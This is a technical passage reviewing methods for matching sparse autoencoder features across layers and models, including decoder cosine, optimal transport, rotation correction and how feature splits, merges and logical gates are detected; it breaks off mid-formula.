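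One-to-one matching adds little computing time for dictionaries of this size. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* reports that pairing two autoencoders with 6,144 features each took a median of 1.7 seconds on an Apple M4 processor. Even if the time grew with the cube of the number of features, pairing two autoencoders with 16,384 features each would take about half a minute.

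### What each score is sensitive to

A data-free score is the same every time because it doesn't depend on a sample of text. Liu and Deng argue more broadly for using weights. They call activation-based interpretation correlational because it shows when a feature is active but not what it does inside the model. They propose predicting a feature's effects from its interactions with the model's weights, then checking the predictions by ablation.

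Data-free scores still depend on text indirectly, because the autoencoders learned their directions from it. A rare feature's correlation depends on a handful of shared tokens. Its decoder cosine avoids that problem, but the feature's direction may be the result of chance in training.

The table adds a third kind of score, the optimal transport distance of Cao and colleagues, which compares the contexts in which two features are most active. The third column covers the case where a downstream feature's activations and threshold both double while its decoder direction keeps length 1.

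| Score | Text used in the main tests | If activations double | If the downstream space rotates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | None | Unchanged | Can fall to 0 |
| Folded decoder product (SAE Match) | None | Doubles | Can fall to 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 10 million tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Optimal transport distance | 128,000 or 1.28 million tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The most serious weakness of the data-free scores is their sensitivity to rotation, though how much this matters depends on whether the two autoencoders come from one model or two.

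### Separately trained models

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, describes more fully the rotation between separately trained models mentioned earlier. He compared nine versions of the small language model Pythia-70M, each trained from a different random seed. One version's autoencoder again failed to reconstruct the others' later layers.

McCann recovered most of the lost performance with a single rotation. He ran the same text through two versions of the model and collected their hidden states in matrices $A$ and $A'$, with one row per token. He then found the orthogonal matrix $R$ that minimizes $\lVert A'R - A \rVert$ (the orthogonal Procrustes problem). After he rotated the second version's hidden states by $R$, the first version's autoencoder explained 85% to 99% of their variance.

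The size of the rotation shows what it would do to decoder cosine. Averaged over all directions in a space of $d$ dimensions, the cosine between a direction and its rotated copy is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(R)}{d} = 1 - \frac{\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2}{2d},$$

where $\lVert R - I \rVert_F$ is the square root of the summed squares of the entries of $R - I$. McCann measured an average of 31.99 for this distance in 512 dimensions, which gives an average cosine of 0.0006. A feature's true counterpart would typically be no closer in direction than a random vector, so decoder cosine could not find it.

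McCann also argues that $R$ is statistically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation, partly because its eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle. The even spread is weak evidence by itself, because a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place has it too and is just as far from the identity. McCann rules out such simple reorderings with a separate check. In *Features of SAEs are universal*, his summary of the work, he invites more scrutiny of the randomness claim than of any other. For feature matching, it is enough to know that the rotation is large.

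Unexpectedly, the decoders matched well without any rotation. At the intermediate layers of Pythia-70M, features had an average best cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 with the features of another version. If the spaces differ by a random rotation, the best of about 4,000 candidates should have a cosine of only about 0.16. McCann concludes that the decoders are aligned while the encoders read from a rotated space. But a decoder has to write in the same space that its encoder reads, so a decoder that had learned the second model's directions should have rotated too.

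One possible explanation is that the autoencoders stayed close to a shared starting point. McCann trained them on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, and if they all began with the same random directions, their decoders could look alike even if they had learned different features. Retraining them from different seeds would be enough to test this. Either way, decoder cosine is a poor criterion here. It should miss real counterparts if the rotation is as large as McCann found, and the high scores he observed did not mean that the autoencoders were interchangeable.

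The recovery in explained variance is also weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In McCann's smaller experiment, which used a two-layer transformer trained on bracket matching, the autoencoder explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real hidden states. It explained only slightly more of the variance of another model's hidden states after rotation, about 98% to 99%. The feature activations are more informative. McCann passed both Pythia versions' hidden states through the same autoencoder and correlated each feature's activations across the two. The average correlation was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation therefore accounts for much of the disagreement between the models, but many individual features still behave differently.

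### Why adjacent layers are easier

Two separately trained models can end up with unrelated coordinates because nothing connects their residual streams. Adjacent layers share one stream, so an arbitrary change of coordinates has to apply to both layers.

Methods for aligning whole models treat the residual stream's coordinates as shared across layers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) aligns two separately trained transformers using a different permutation for each layer's MLP units, but a single orthogonal matrix for the entire residual stream. One matrix would not be enough if every layer had its own arbitrary coordinates.

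*Off-Axis, On Purpose* cites a finding that models keep 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy when researchers delete a layer or swap two neighbours. This is further evidence that the coordinates change little from one layer to the next, because a swapped layer receives a hidden state from the wrong depth and could hardly process it correctly otherwise.

A concept's direction can change from layer to layer even when the layers share coordinates. *Geometric Evolution Maps* found that the directions at entry and exit were nearly perpendicular in 15.4% of cases, and that a single layer sometimes rotated the direction by a large angle. Cosine matching between adjacent layers can therefore fail for some features even when it works for most.

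McCann's correction could help with these cases. Every token has a hidden state at both layers, so researchers could fit a rotation $R$ from one layer to the next and score pairs by $d'_j \cdot (R\,d_i)$ instead of $d'_j \cdot d_i$. Fitting $R$ would require some text, but far less than estimating correlations for rare features. If the correction produced many more matches in the early layers, that would support the view that rotation makes those layers hard to match. However, a single rotation per layer can't correct for concepts that rotate in different ways.

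### Comparing contexts by optimal transport

Cao and colleagues avoid comparing directions at all. They represent a feature by the tokens on which it is most active, and ask how much work it would take to turn one feature's set of tokens into the other's. For a downstream feature, the method has five steps:

1. Run text through the model and list the 500 tokens on which each feature is most active. Divide each activation by the list's total, so that the weights of a feature's tokens add up to 1.
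2. Represent every listed token by its vector at the downstream layer. This works for upstream features too, because the same tokens pass through both layers.
3. Compute the weighted average of each feature's vectors, its centroid, and keep the 25 upstream features whose centroids are closest to the downstream feature's.
4. For each of these candidates, find the cheapest way to move the downstream feature's weights onto the candidate's tokens, where moving a weight costs its size times the distance it travels.
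5. Choose the candidate with the lowest total cost.

If $w_p$ and $v_q$ are the weights of the two features' tokens and $x_p$ and $x_q$ are the tokens' vectors, the cost in step 4 is

$$D = \min_{\pi \ge 0} \sum_{p,q} \pi_{pq}\, \lVert x_p - x_q \rVert, \qquad \sum_q \pi_{pq} = w_p, \quad \sum_p \pi_{pq} = v_q.$$

Here $\pi_{pq}$ is the amount of weight that moves from token $p$ to token $q$. This minimum is called the Wasserstein distance, and Cao and colleagues approximate it with the fast Sinkhorn algorithm. Step 3 saves time, since comparing two lists of 500 tokens requires 250,000 distances. The assignment rule is a backward nearest-neighbour search, so several downstream features can match the same upstream feature.

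Two contexts per feature are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that the downstream layer's space is a line. A downstream feature has activations of 6 on a token at position 0 and 4 on a token at position 10, so its weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Upstream feature S has activations of 20 on tokens at positions 1 and 11, so its weights are 0.5 and 0.5. The cheapest plan is:

| | To S's token at 1 | To S's token at 11 |
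|---|---|---|
| From the token at 0 (weight 0.6) | Move 0.5 a distance of 1 | Move 0.1 a distance of 11 |
| From the token at 10 (weight 0.4) | Move nothing | Move 0.4 a distance of 1 |

The total cost is 0.5 + 1.1 + 0.4 = 2.0. Another upstream feature, R, has equal weights on tokens at positions 3 and 5. Its optimal plan has a total cost of 1.5 + 0.5 + 2.0 = 4.0, so the method selects S. Matching by centroids alone would have selected R, because its centroid is at 4, the same as the downstream feature's, while S's is at 6. The centroids don't show that the downstream feature responds to two very different contexts and that R responds to neither.

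Multiplying all of S's activations by 10 would change nothing, because step 1 divides by the total. Rotating either layer's space makes no difference either, because the method never uses the upstream layer's coordinates and rotating the downstream space preserves the distances between tokens. Optimal transport alone doesn't guarantee that rotation has no effect. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) describes its own transport method as sensitive to rotation, and reports better alignments between vision models after adding a fitted rotation. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by looking up both features' tokens at the same layer.

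Unlike correlation, the method also doesn't require two features to be active on the same tokens. If an upstream feature is most active on one set of passages about panic and a downstream feature on another, their correlation may be low, but the passages' vectors could be close together. This could help match the abstract features that correlation tends to miss. But it could also match two features that respond to different details of similar passages.

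### When is a match stable?

A different sample of text would change the lists of tokens and therefore the distances. Cao and colleagues prove a condition under which the match stays the same. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the closest and second-closest upstream features, measured with the distances that unlimited text would give. If every estimated distance is within $\epsilon$ of its true value, the method picks the same feature whenever

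$$\Delta > 2\epsilon.$$

In the example, the gap is 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0, so the match is safe if every error is below 1.0. In the worst case, S's distance would rise to just under 3.0 and R's would fall to just over 3.0, so S would still be closer.

The condition guarantees that a sample gives the same nearest feature as unlimited text would, but not that this feature has the same meaning as the downstream feature, or that the downstream feature has a counterpart at all. It is also no help when two upstream features are almost equally close, which is likely in a large dictionary with many related features. When Cao and colleagues reran their method with the same settings, they got the same match for 86% to 98% of features, depending on the layers, so some features evidently have candidates too close for the method to choose between reliably.

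### A test against the weight-based methods

Cao and colleagues compared their method with decoder cosine, a version of SAE Match, and attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much an upstream feature contributes to a downstream one. They sampled 100 features for each pair of layers. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, described each feature from its most activating text, then judged from the descriptions whether the matched features were "similar", "maybe" or "different". These are the percentages judged similar:

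| Layers | Transport | Decoder cosine | SAE Match version | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 5 and 6 | 68.2 | 66.2 | 55.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-2 small, 5 and 11 | 23.2 | 20.0 | 22.2 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6 | 20.4 | 17.2 | 27.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6 | 10.0 | 6.6 | 13.0 |

On GPT-2 small, transport and decoder cosine were practically tied. Between layers 5 and 6, they differed by about two features out of 100. The published intervals, roughly 2 percentage points either way, reflect only the variation in the judge's answers over five runs. Sampling 100 features adds about 8 points of uncertainty to a rate near 68%, although comparing methods on the same features removes some of it. In the rerun, transport scored 72.2%, a bigger change than its lead over cosine. On Gemma 2 2B, the 38-point lead between layers 12 and 13 is much too large to be noise.

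These results don't fit well with Cao and colleagues' objection that decoder comparisons fail mainly across many layers. On GPT-2 small, transport had no clear advantage between layers 5 and 11 either, while on Gemma 2 2B it had a large advantage even between adjacent layers. The size of the advantage depended more on the model, or on another difference between the two experiments, than on the distance between layers.

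Cosine similarity worked well on GPT-2 small, although Balcells and colleagues had found it unpromising on the same model. However, the two studies used different autoencoders.

### Residual streams and MLP outputs

The most important difference between the experiments is probably that the GPT-2 autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, while the Gemma ones reconstruct the outputs of MLP blocks. A running sum links the residual streams of neighbouring layers, but it does not link the MLP outputs at layers 12 and 13. If layer 12's MLP writes a "panic" feature into the stream, the stream carries it forward, but layer 13's MLP output may not contain it.

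Decoder cosine matches features that keep the same direction from one layer to the next, so it should find few matches between the MLP outputs of adjacent layers, even if it works well on a residual stream. Laptev and colleagues compared MLP features with the residual stream of the same layer, not with the next layer's MLP features.

Transport can still find matches between MLP outputs because two MLPs can respond to the same text by writing different vectors. One might respond to "panic" by adding information about fear, and the next by adding information about financial markets. Transport would match these features and cosine would not. The match is correct if the aim is to find features with the same trigger, but describing the second feature as a continuation of the first would be misleading.

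The two experiments also used different models and types of autoencoder (TopK for GPT-2, JumpReLU for Gemma), so they don't show whether the location of the autoencoders caused the gap. Repeating the Gemma experiment with Gemma Scope's residual-stream autoencoders would show how much of the gap remains.

### How Cao and colleagues implemented SAE Match

This comparison uses a modified version of SAE Match. Balagansky and colleagues multiply each feature's decoder direction by the feature's learned threshold. Cao and colleagues instead multiply it by the feature's smallest positive activation in their text, which makes the method depend on data, though for Gemma they could have used the learned thresholds. Their version also uses only the decoder. This should matter little, since decoder-only matching had done about as well as the full method on Gemma's residual stream.

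The assignment rule is a bigger concern. Cao and colleagues describe the original method as a one-to-one assignment, but for their own version they give only a table of distances. They say that, given such a table, features are matched by nearest neighbours. If they matched features this way in their own version, the scaling could have badly distorted the matches.

Suppose a downstream feature has a scale of 1. One upstream candidate has a decoder cosine of 0.8 with it and a scale of 3, while another is perpendicular to it and has a scale of 0.1. The squared distances are

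$$1 + 9 - 2 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 5.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 + 0.01 - 0 = 1.01,$$

so nearest-neighbour matching picks the perpendicular feature. Every downstream feature can make the same mistake, because nothing stops them from sharing a partner with a tiny scale. A permutation limits the damage, since it can use each upstream feature only once. The scores of 55.6% and 17.2% may therefore understate how well the original method would do.

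The decoder cosine baseline is closer to the method of Laptev and colleagues, who also mostly used nearest neighbours. To find paths across several layers, Cao and colleagues also tested chaining matches between adjacent layers. On GPT-2 small, chaining cosine matches from layer 5 to layer 11 produced 7.8% similar pairs, compared with 20.0% for matching the two layers directly. In this test, errors that built up along the chain did more harm than the drift that chaining is supposed to handle.

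### Contexts matter more than transport

The transport method's advantage seems to come mainly from comparing the features' centroids. Cao and colleagues tested a simpler version that uses only the distance between centroids, with no transport plan. It scored 66.4% on layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small and 55.2% on layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, close to the full method's 68.2% and 58.6%. Between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma, it scored higher than the full method, at 39.6% compared with 33.6%. Cases like the one in the example, where averaging hides two distinct contexts, seem to be uncommon or to make little difference to the judge.

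On Gemma, representing each feature by only the token on which it was most active gave 37.6% similar pairs between layers 12 and 13, compared with 20.4% for decoder cosine. Sixteen tokens gave 61.0%, and using more did not help further. So nearly all of the advantage on Gemma comes from comparing features by the text that activates them. On GPT-2 small, one token gave 51.8%, which is worse than cosine.

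This comparison leaves out rare features, for which data-based methods should be least reliable. Cao and colleagues sampled only features with at least 30 activations in their text. This excludes features active on fewer than about one token in 4,300 for GPT-2 small, which had 128,000 tokens of text, and about one in 43,000 for Gemma 2 2B, which had ten times as much.

### Problems with the measures

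The judge's labels may favour methods that use activations. The descriptions come from the text that activates each feature most strongly, and transport chooses pairs whose most activating text is similar. Two features would count as similar or different based on the text they respond to, regardless of the directions they write in or the effects they have. This measure is also far from causal influence. Attribution patching looks for the upstream features that contribute most to a downstream one, but only 8.6% of its pairs in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small were labelled similar, so a feature's causes need not resemble it.

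Two other measures don't have this bias, but the methods scored almost the same on both. Cao and colleagues replaced downstream features with their upstream matches and measured the model's prediction loss and the explained variance. For layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2 small, transport, cosine and SAE Match had losses of 3.775, 3.774 and 3.776, and all three explained about 98.7% of the variance. For layers 12 and 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the losses differed only in the fourth decimal place, and cosine had the lowest.

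Cao and colleagues take their consistently strong results on these measures as evidence that the matched features have similar functions. But attribution patching still explained 98.6% of the variance on GPT-2 small, even though fewer than one in ten of its pairs were judged similar. Since explained variance stayed this high with so many poor matches, it can't confirm that other matches are good.

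In a further experiment, on features for adding two single-digit numbers, ten volunteers rated the transport matches well above the others, without knowing which method had produced which match. They judged the matches from plots of each feature's activation on all 100 sums, which show, for example, whether a feature responds only when the first number is 5. The plots give a more objective standard than written descriptions, but they too show only when a feature is active. The experiment also matched each feature to another feature in the same layer. An autoencoder has little reason to learn two features that write in nearly the same direction, so there were few close matches to find by decoder cosine.

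### Matching by what a feature does

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (November 2026) tests matches by their function, without relying on descriptions. It compares autoencoders trained from different random seeds on the same layer of a vision model, not autoencoders at different layers of a language model, so its results apply only indirectly to matching across layers.

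The study paired features one to one by decoder cosine. It removed a feature from the hidden states, recorded the change $\delta$ in the model's final output, and did the same for the feature's match to get $\delta'$. The output error is

$$\frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2},$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. A match whose removal had the right effect at half the strength would only just pass.

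The study tested 2,560 pairs in each of three settings across two vision models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The pass rate was 12% for layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% for layer 11 of SigLIP, and 70% for layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller dictionary. Control pairs, including those made by shuffling the matches among the trained features, almost never passed. Matching by decoder cosine therefore finds features with the same function far more often than chance, but most of the matched pairs in layer 6 of DINOv2 failed the test.

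High cosines were necessary but not sufficient for a pair to pass. Every pair that passed in these settings had decoder and encoder cosines above 0.7. Among all pairs above that level, 59%, 79% and 89% passed in the three settings. In a test that moved the encoder directions to different features but left the decoders unchanged, every pair had a decoder cosine of 1 and none passed.

A formula from the study shows how weights and data fit together. Instead of comparing effects on the final output, it compares what the two features add to the hidden state. Let $c$ be the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' lists of activations, and $r$ the length of the second list divided by the length of the first. Relative to the first feature's contribution, the squared difference is

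$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho.$$

Decoder cosine measures only $c$. Correlation is closely related to $\rho$ for features that are mostly inactive, and neither criterion measures $r$. Two features can score high on both criteria and still exceed the error limit of 0.25. For example, two features of equal strength with $c = \rho = 0.9$ have an error of $2 - 2 \times 0.81 = 0.38$. With $c = \rho = 0.95$, the error is 0.195, which is within the limit.

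Predicting from this error whether a pair would pass the full test gave 23 to 34 wrong predictions out of 2,560 in each setting. A rule that used only the decoder and encoder cosines, with cutoffs fitted in a separate setting, gave 57 to 86 wrong predictions. For layer 6 of DINOv2, computing the error added 0.01 seconds per pair, while running the remaining layers for the full test added about 1.1 seconds.

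Both tests would need changes to work across layers. The formula assumes that the two features write in the same coordinates, which is reasonable for neighbouring residual streams but less so after a rotation, and $r$ would have to allow for the growth of the hidden states. In the output test, even a perfect match could fail, because removing an upstream feature also changes what the next layer computes, while removing its downstream match comes too late to affect that computation. Researchers would need a more lenient limit or a way to hold the layer's other computations fixed.

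## Splits and merges

Suppose an upstream feature U is active on 1,000 of a million tokens and splits into two downstream features, its children. D1 is active on 600 of those tokens, D2 on the other 400, and neither is active anywhere else. U might respond to the word "evidence" in any context, D1 to evidence in court and D2 to evidence of other kinds. Balcells and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where a layer 2 feature detects "evidence" in court cases, economics and science, and a related layer 4 feature specialises in court evidence.

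Let U's decoder cosine be 0.8 with D1 and 0.6 with D2. The similarity scores are then:

| Score | U and D1 | U and D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Necessity | 1 | 1 |
| Sufficiency | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correlation (active or not) | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Necessity is 1 because U is active whenever either child is. Sufficiency is lower because each child is inactive on its sibling's tokens.

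### What each method finds

One-to-one matching must give every feature a partner, so the example needs another upstream feature, V, which is unrelated to the split. V has a cosine similarity of 0.05 with D1 and 0.10 with D2.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, searching from upstream | U–D1, with no link from U to D2 |
| Nearest neighbour, searching from downstream | U–D1 and U–D2 |
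| Nearest neighbours that agree in both directions | U–D1 only |
| Permutation matching | U–D1 and V–D2 |
| All pairs with a correlation of at least 0.95 | None |
| All pairs with a necessity of at least 0.95 | U–D1 and U–D2 |

The backward search finds the whole split, but only because no other upstream feature resembles D2 more than U does. If another upstream feature had a cosine similarity of 0.65 with D2, the search would match D2 to that feature instead of U, and the split would look like an ordinary one-to-one match between U and D1.

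Permutation matching allows U only one partner, so it pairs U with D1 and D2 with the unrelated V. These pairs have a total cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.65 for the alternative. But if V's cosine with D1 were 0.5, the best total would come from pairing U with its weaker child, D2, and V with D1. Folding can also change which child is matched with U, because it multiplies each cosine by the two features' thresholds. If V's scores are negligible, U is matched with D2 once D2's threshold is more than a third higher than D1's.

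The optimal transport method of Cao and colleagues searches backward, so it can find both children too. Suppose the court contexts all lie at one point in the downstream space and the others at a second, a distance $L$ away. U has 60% of its weight at the first point and 40% at the second. D1's weight is all at the first point, so its transport cost is $0.4L$. D2's is all at the second, so its cost is $0.6L$. The smaller child again has the weaker match, because more of U's contexts belong to its sibling.

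A feature U in one layer can split into two features, D1 and D2, in the next. With a correlation cutoff of 0.95, U seems to disappear and D1 and D2 seem to be new, even though the two together are active on exactly the tokens that activated U.

### Why a split lowers the correlation

Suvorikova and colleagues derive the correlations in this example from a general model of splitting. Each child copies the parent's activation on its own tokens and is inactive elsewhere. If $m$ is the parent's mean squared activation and $m_i$ is the part that comes from child $i$'s tokens, the similarity between parent and child is

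$$\rho_i = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}.$$

Their measure resembles Pearson correlation but does not subtract the means, which makes almost no difference for features this rare. When U is equally strong on all its tokens, the scores are $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.77$ for D1 and $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$ for D2. If U were twice as strong on D2's tokens, the scores would be 0.52 for D1 and 0.85 for D2, and a forward search by correlation would choose D2 even though it has fewer tokens.

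The squared similarities of the children add up to 1, so they can't all be high. With $n$ equal children, each has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two children, 0.50 for four and 0.32 for ten. No cutoff above 0.71 can reveal a clean split, and at 0.95 a child passes only if it accounts for more than about 90% of the parent's squared activation.

This limit applies when the children are rarely active together. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) includes this condition in its definition of feature splitting, where the broad feature is approximately the union of narrower ones that barely overlap. The paper points out that heavy overlap would activate many features on the same input and so conflict with sparsity. It discusses larger autoencoders at a single layer, but the sparsity argument should hold for any downstream autoencoder.

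Decoder cosine has the same limit if the children write in perpendicular directions, as they could in the example, where $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. But features for related topics may write in similar directions even if they are never active together. If two children have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, a parent midway between them has a cosine of 0.95 with both. Decoder cosine can therefore reveal some splits that correlation cannot, at least with a strict cutoff.

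An apparent split may also occur only because the downstream dictionary is finer-grained. To check, researchers could train a linear classifier on the upstream hidden states to distinguish tokens that activate D1 from those that activate D2. If it succeeded, the distinction was already present at the upstream layer.

### The same example as a merge

Reversing the example turns it into a merge. Two upstream features, U1 and U2, are active on 600 and 400 tokens, and one downstream feature, D, is active on all 1,000. Cosine, Jaccard similarity and correlation stay the same because they are symmetric. Necessity and sufficiency swap, so sufficiency is 1 for both pairs, and necessity is 0.6 for U1 and 0.4 for U2.

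For merges, the forward nearest-neighbour search does better than the backward search, the reverse of the result for splits. The forward search links both U1 and U2 to D, while the backward search links D only to U1. Laptev and colleagues mostly search backward, which suits splits but finds only one source of a merged feature in the previous residual stream. Permutation matching again keeps one correct pair and matches the other upstream feature to a leftover one, and the correlation cutoff of 0.95 again leaves all three features unmatched.

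Keeping every link that either search finds would cover both splits and merges, and allow the number of links to vary between features. But each search gives every feature a counterpart, however poor the match, so the combined list would still need a minimum score.

### Dividing a feature between counterparts

Suvorikova and colleagues offer an alternative to choosing whole pairs, which is to divide each feature among its counterparts. Cao and colleagues use optimal transport to compare the contexts of two features. Suvorikova and colleagues instead use it as an assignment rule for entire dictionaries. Each feature has a weight proportional to its mean squared activation, and the weights in each dictionary add up to 1. If $a_j$ and $b_k$ are the weights in the two dictionaries, the plan $P$ minimises

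$$\sum_{j,k} P_{jk}\,c_{jk}, \qquad \sum_k P_{jk} = a_j, \quad \sum_j P_{jk} = b_k,$$

where the cost $c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk})$ is low for features that are active together. In practice, they add a term that spreads the plan out slightly and makes it fast to compute.

In the example split, the plan sends 60% of U's weight to D1 and 40% to D2, and each child receives all its weight from U. The plan shows both where each parent's weight goes and where each child's weight comes from, so we can use it to distinguish a split from a merge without choosing a search direction.

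The fractions can also describe partial matches. In one comparison of two small autoencoders, both dictionaries had a feature whose top tokens included "mom", "dad" and "my". The plan assigned 98.75% of the first feature's weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second feature's weight. The second feature therefore covered most of what the first did, and much else.

Another case they model is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Suppose an upstream feature for countries is active on 1,000 tokens and another for Estonia is active on 100 of these. Downstream, the country feature is inactive on the Estonia tokens, and the Estonia feature represents both contributions. If the upstream country feature is equally strong on all its tokens, the plan assigns 90% of that feature's weight to its downstream counterpart and 10% to the Estonia feature.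 Nearest-neighbour matching and permutation matching would probably both match the main pairs correctly. But the correlation between the two country features is $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 0.949, so a cutoff of 0.95 would narrowly exclude that pair.

All the experiments compare autoencoders trained on the same layer with different random seeds. The method could also work between layers, because its activation costs don't require the two dictionaries to share directions. The fractions depend on the text. For 64-feature autoencoders trained on a tiny story-writing model, a fraction differed between stories about animals and stories about family in 91 of 120 tests. In the worked example of a split, a collection of court judgments would raise D1's share well above 60%.

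### Choosing the number of links

Top-$k$ matching is a simpler way to allow several counterparts. In the worked example of a split, a forward search with $k = 2$ correctly returns both children. With $k = 5$, it also returns three features unrelated to the split.

Features that don't split cause a larger problem. In a dictionary of 16,384 features where 10% split in two and the rest have a single counterpart, matching with $k = 1$ would miss 1,638 second children. Matching with $k = 2$ would find them but also add 14,746 false links, so at best 55% of all the links would be correct. Laptev and colleagues require scores to be positive, but this would remove few of the false links, because a feature's second-best cosine among thousands of candidates is almost always positive.

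Their deactivation experiment shows a related problem. With $k = 5$, they counted a predecessor as active if at least one of its five candidates was active. They found many more active predecessors than with the other methods, and many more features that seemed to come from both the residual stream and the MLP. Some of the extra predecessors may be real sources that $k = 1$ misses. But at least one of five candidates is also more likely to be active by coincidence, so the count would have risen even if every feature had only one source.

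A split also causes a problem when researchers use matches to pass activations between layers, because U's activation doesn't determine which child should be active. Suppose U and the correct child always have an activation of 1, and the two children write in perpendicular directions. Sending everything to D1 is right on 600 tokens and gives a squared error of 2 on the other 400, for an average of 0.8. Activating both children on every token, weighted by their cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, lowers the average error to 0.56. Using two counterparts should therefore help if many features split.

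Laptev and colleagues found that on Gemma 2 2B, matching each feature to a weighted pair of neighbours worked worse than matching it to its single nearest neighbour. Perhaps few features split evenly between the two layers they tested, so the second link hurt unsplit features more than it helped split ones. The weighted version also used folded weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of neighbours, $k$.

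### AND-like and OR-like relations

A downstream feature can also depend on a combination of upstream features, and necessity and sufficiency help find such combinations. If a downstream feature has a necessity of 0.99 with each of two upstream features, both are active on at least 98% of its tokens, which resembles an AND gate. If two upstream features each have a sufficiency near 1, the downstream feature is active on nearly every token where either is active. This resembles an OR gate, and it is the pattern in the worked merge.

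Balcells and colleagues looked for downstream features with exactly two upstream neighbours at a score of 0.999 or more. Their examples include:

| Relation | Upstream features | Downstream feature |
|---|---|---|
| AND-like | Places in the Baltic region; place names, especially in Estonia, and people linked to legal matters | Estonia |
| AND-like | Animals, specifically sheep; the word "Lamb" | Lamb |
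| OR-like | Organisations with "Life" in their name; terms such as "MetLife Stadium" and "Half-Life" | The term "Life" |
| OR-like | Current status or ongoing actions; current states or events | The word "currently" |

In the Estonia example, the two upstream descriptions overlap at Estonia, while the downstream "Life" feature combines two narrower uses of the word. When the researchers compared examples by hand, they found necessity and sufficiency gave clearer relations than correlation or Jaccard similarity. They also warn that the logic becomes less accurate as the number of neighbours grows. If each neighbour is active on 99% of the downstream feature's tokens, two neighbours are guaranteed to be active together on at least 98% of those tokens, but ten are guaranteed to be active together on only 90%.

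These scores test only half of each logical relation. Suppose two upstream features are both active on 500 tokens, and a downstream feature is active on 50 of those and nowhere else. Its necessity is 1 with both upstream features, but an AND gate would have made it active on all 500. Checking for an AND gate also requires the share of jointly active tokens on which the downstream feature is active, which scores for pairs of features cannot provide. Likewise, two upstream features can have a sufficiency of 1 with a downstream feature that is mostly active on other tokens, for reasons unrelated to either of them.

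Overlapping upstream features can also look like a gate. If the upstream Estonia feature were active only when the Baltic one was, a downstream feature that just continued the Estonia feature would have a necessity of 1 with both. The data would look like an AND gate even though the Baltic feature had contributed nothing. The "currently" example is doubtful for a similar reason. Its two upstream features have nearly the same description, so they may be two copies of one feature.

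### Testing for a gate

Identifying a logical gate requires interventions, because a gate describes what would happen if an input changed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of gate. With an AND gate, the downstream unit has its effect only if all its inputs are present. With an OR gate, any one input is enough. With an ADDER gate, the contributions of all the inputs add up.

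They compare two kinds of intervention. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one input's activation with zero or with a value from altered text. Denoising starts from a run on altered text and restores one input's normal activation. With two inputs, the expected results are:

| Gate | Remove one input when both are present | Restore one input when both are missing |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large change | No change |
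| OR | No change | Large change |
| ADDER | Partial change | Partial change |

Noising alone therefore misses OR gates, and denoising alone misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two to tell all three apart. They study connections between larger components, such as attention heads, but the same reasoning applies to autoencoder features. They also found that OR gates typically link backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often connect necessary paths with different functions.

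Balcells and colleagues ablated one upstream feature at a time, so their experiments could not have confirmed an OR gate. Testing the "Life" example would require removing each upstream feature separately and then both together. In a real OR gate, the downstream feature should stay active after either single removal but not after the joint one.

An autoencoder can produce an AND gate or an OR gate from addition. Suppose each of two upstream features adds 1 to a downstream feature's pre-activation. With a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5, the downstream feature activates only when both inputs are active, like an AND gate. With a threshold of 0.5, one input is enough to activate it, like an OR gate, but its activation is 1 with one input and 2 with both, so its strength behaves like an ADDER. Researchers testing for gates should therefore report whether they measure only if a feature is active or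 also how strongly.

### Joint effects of residual and MLP features

Droste and colleagues looked for downstream features that depend on two upstream sources at once. They studied triples of a feature $s$ in the residual stream before a layer, a feature $u$ in the layer's MLP output, and a feature $t$ in the residual stream after the layer. Their main experiment used layers 7 and 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained a TopK autoencoder with 33,024 features for each of the three positions.

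Testing every possible triple would have been impractical. On each token, the researchers encoded the layer 8 hidden state with and without the MLP's output to measure how much the MLP changed each target feature, and kept the triples with the largest product of $s$'s activation, $u$'s activation and the change in $t$. After 20 million tokens they had 199 million candidates, which they reduced to 262,735 using minimum counts and further pruning.

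They scored each remaining triple by how much more active the target was when both sources were present than their separate effects would predict. If $z$ is the target's activation and $\mathrm{sd}(z)$ its standard deviation, the interaction score is

$$I = \frac{E[z \mid s,u] - E[z \mid s] - E[z \mid u] + E[z]}{\mathrm{sd}(z)},$$

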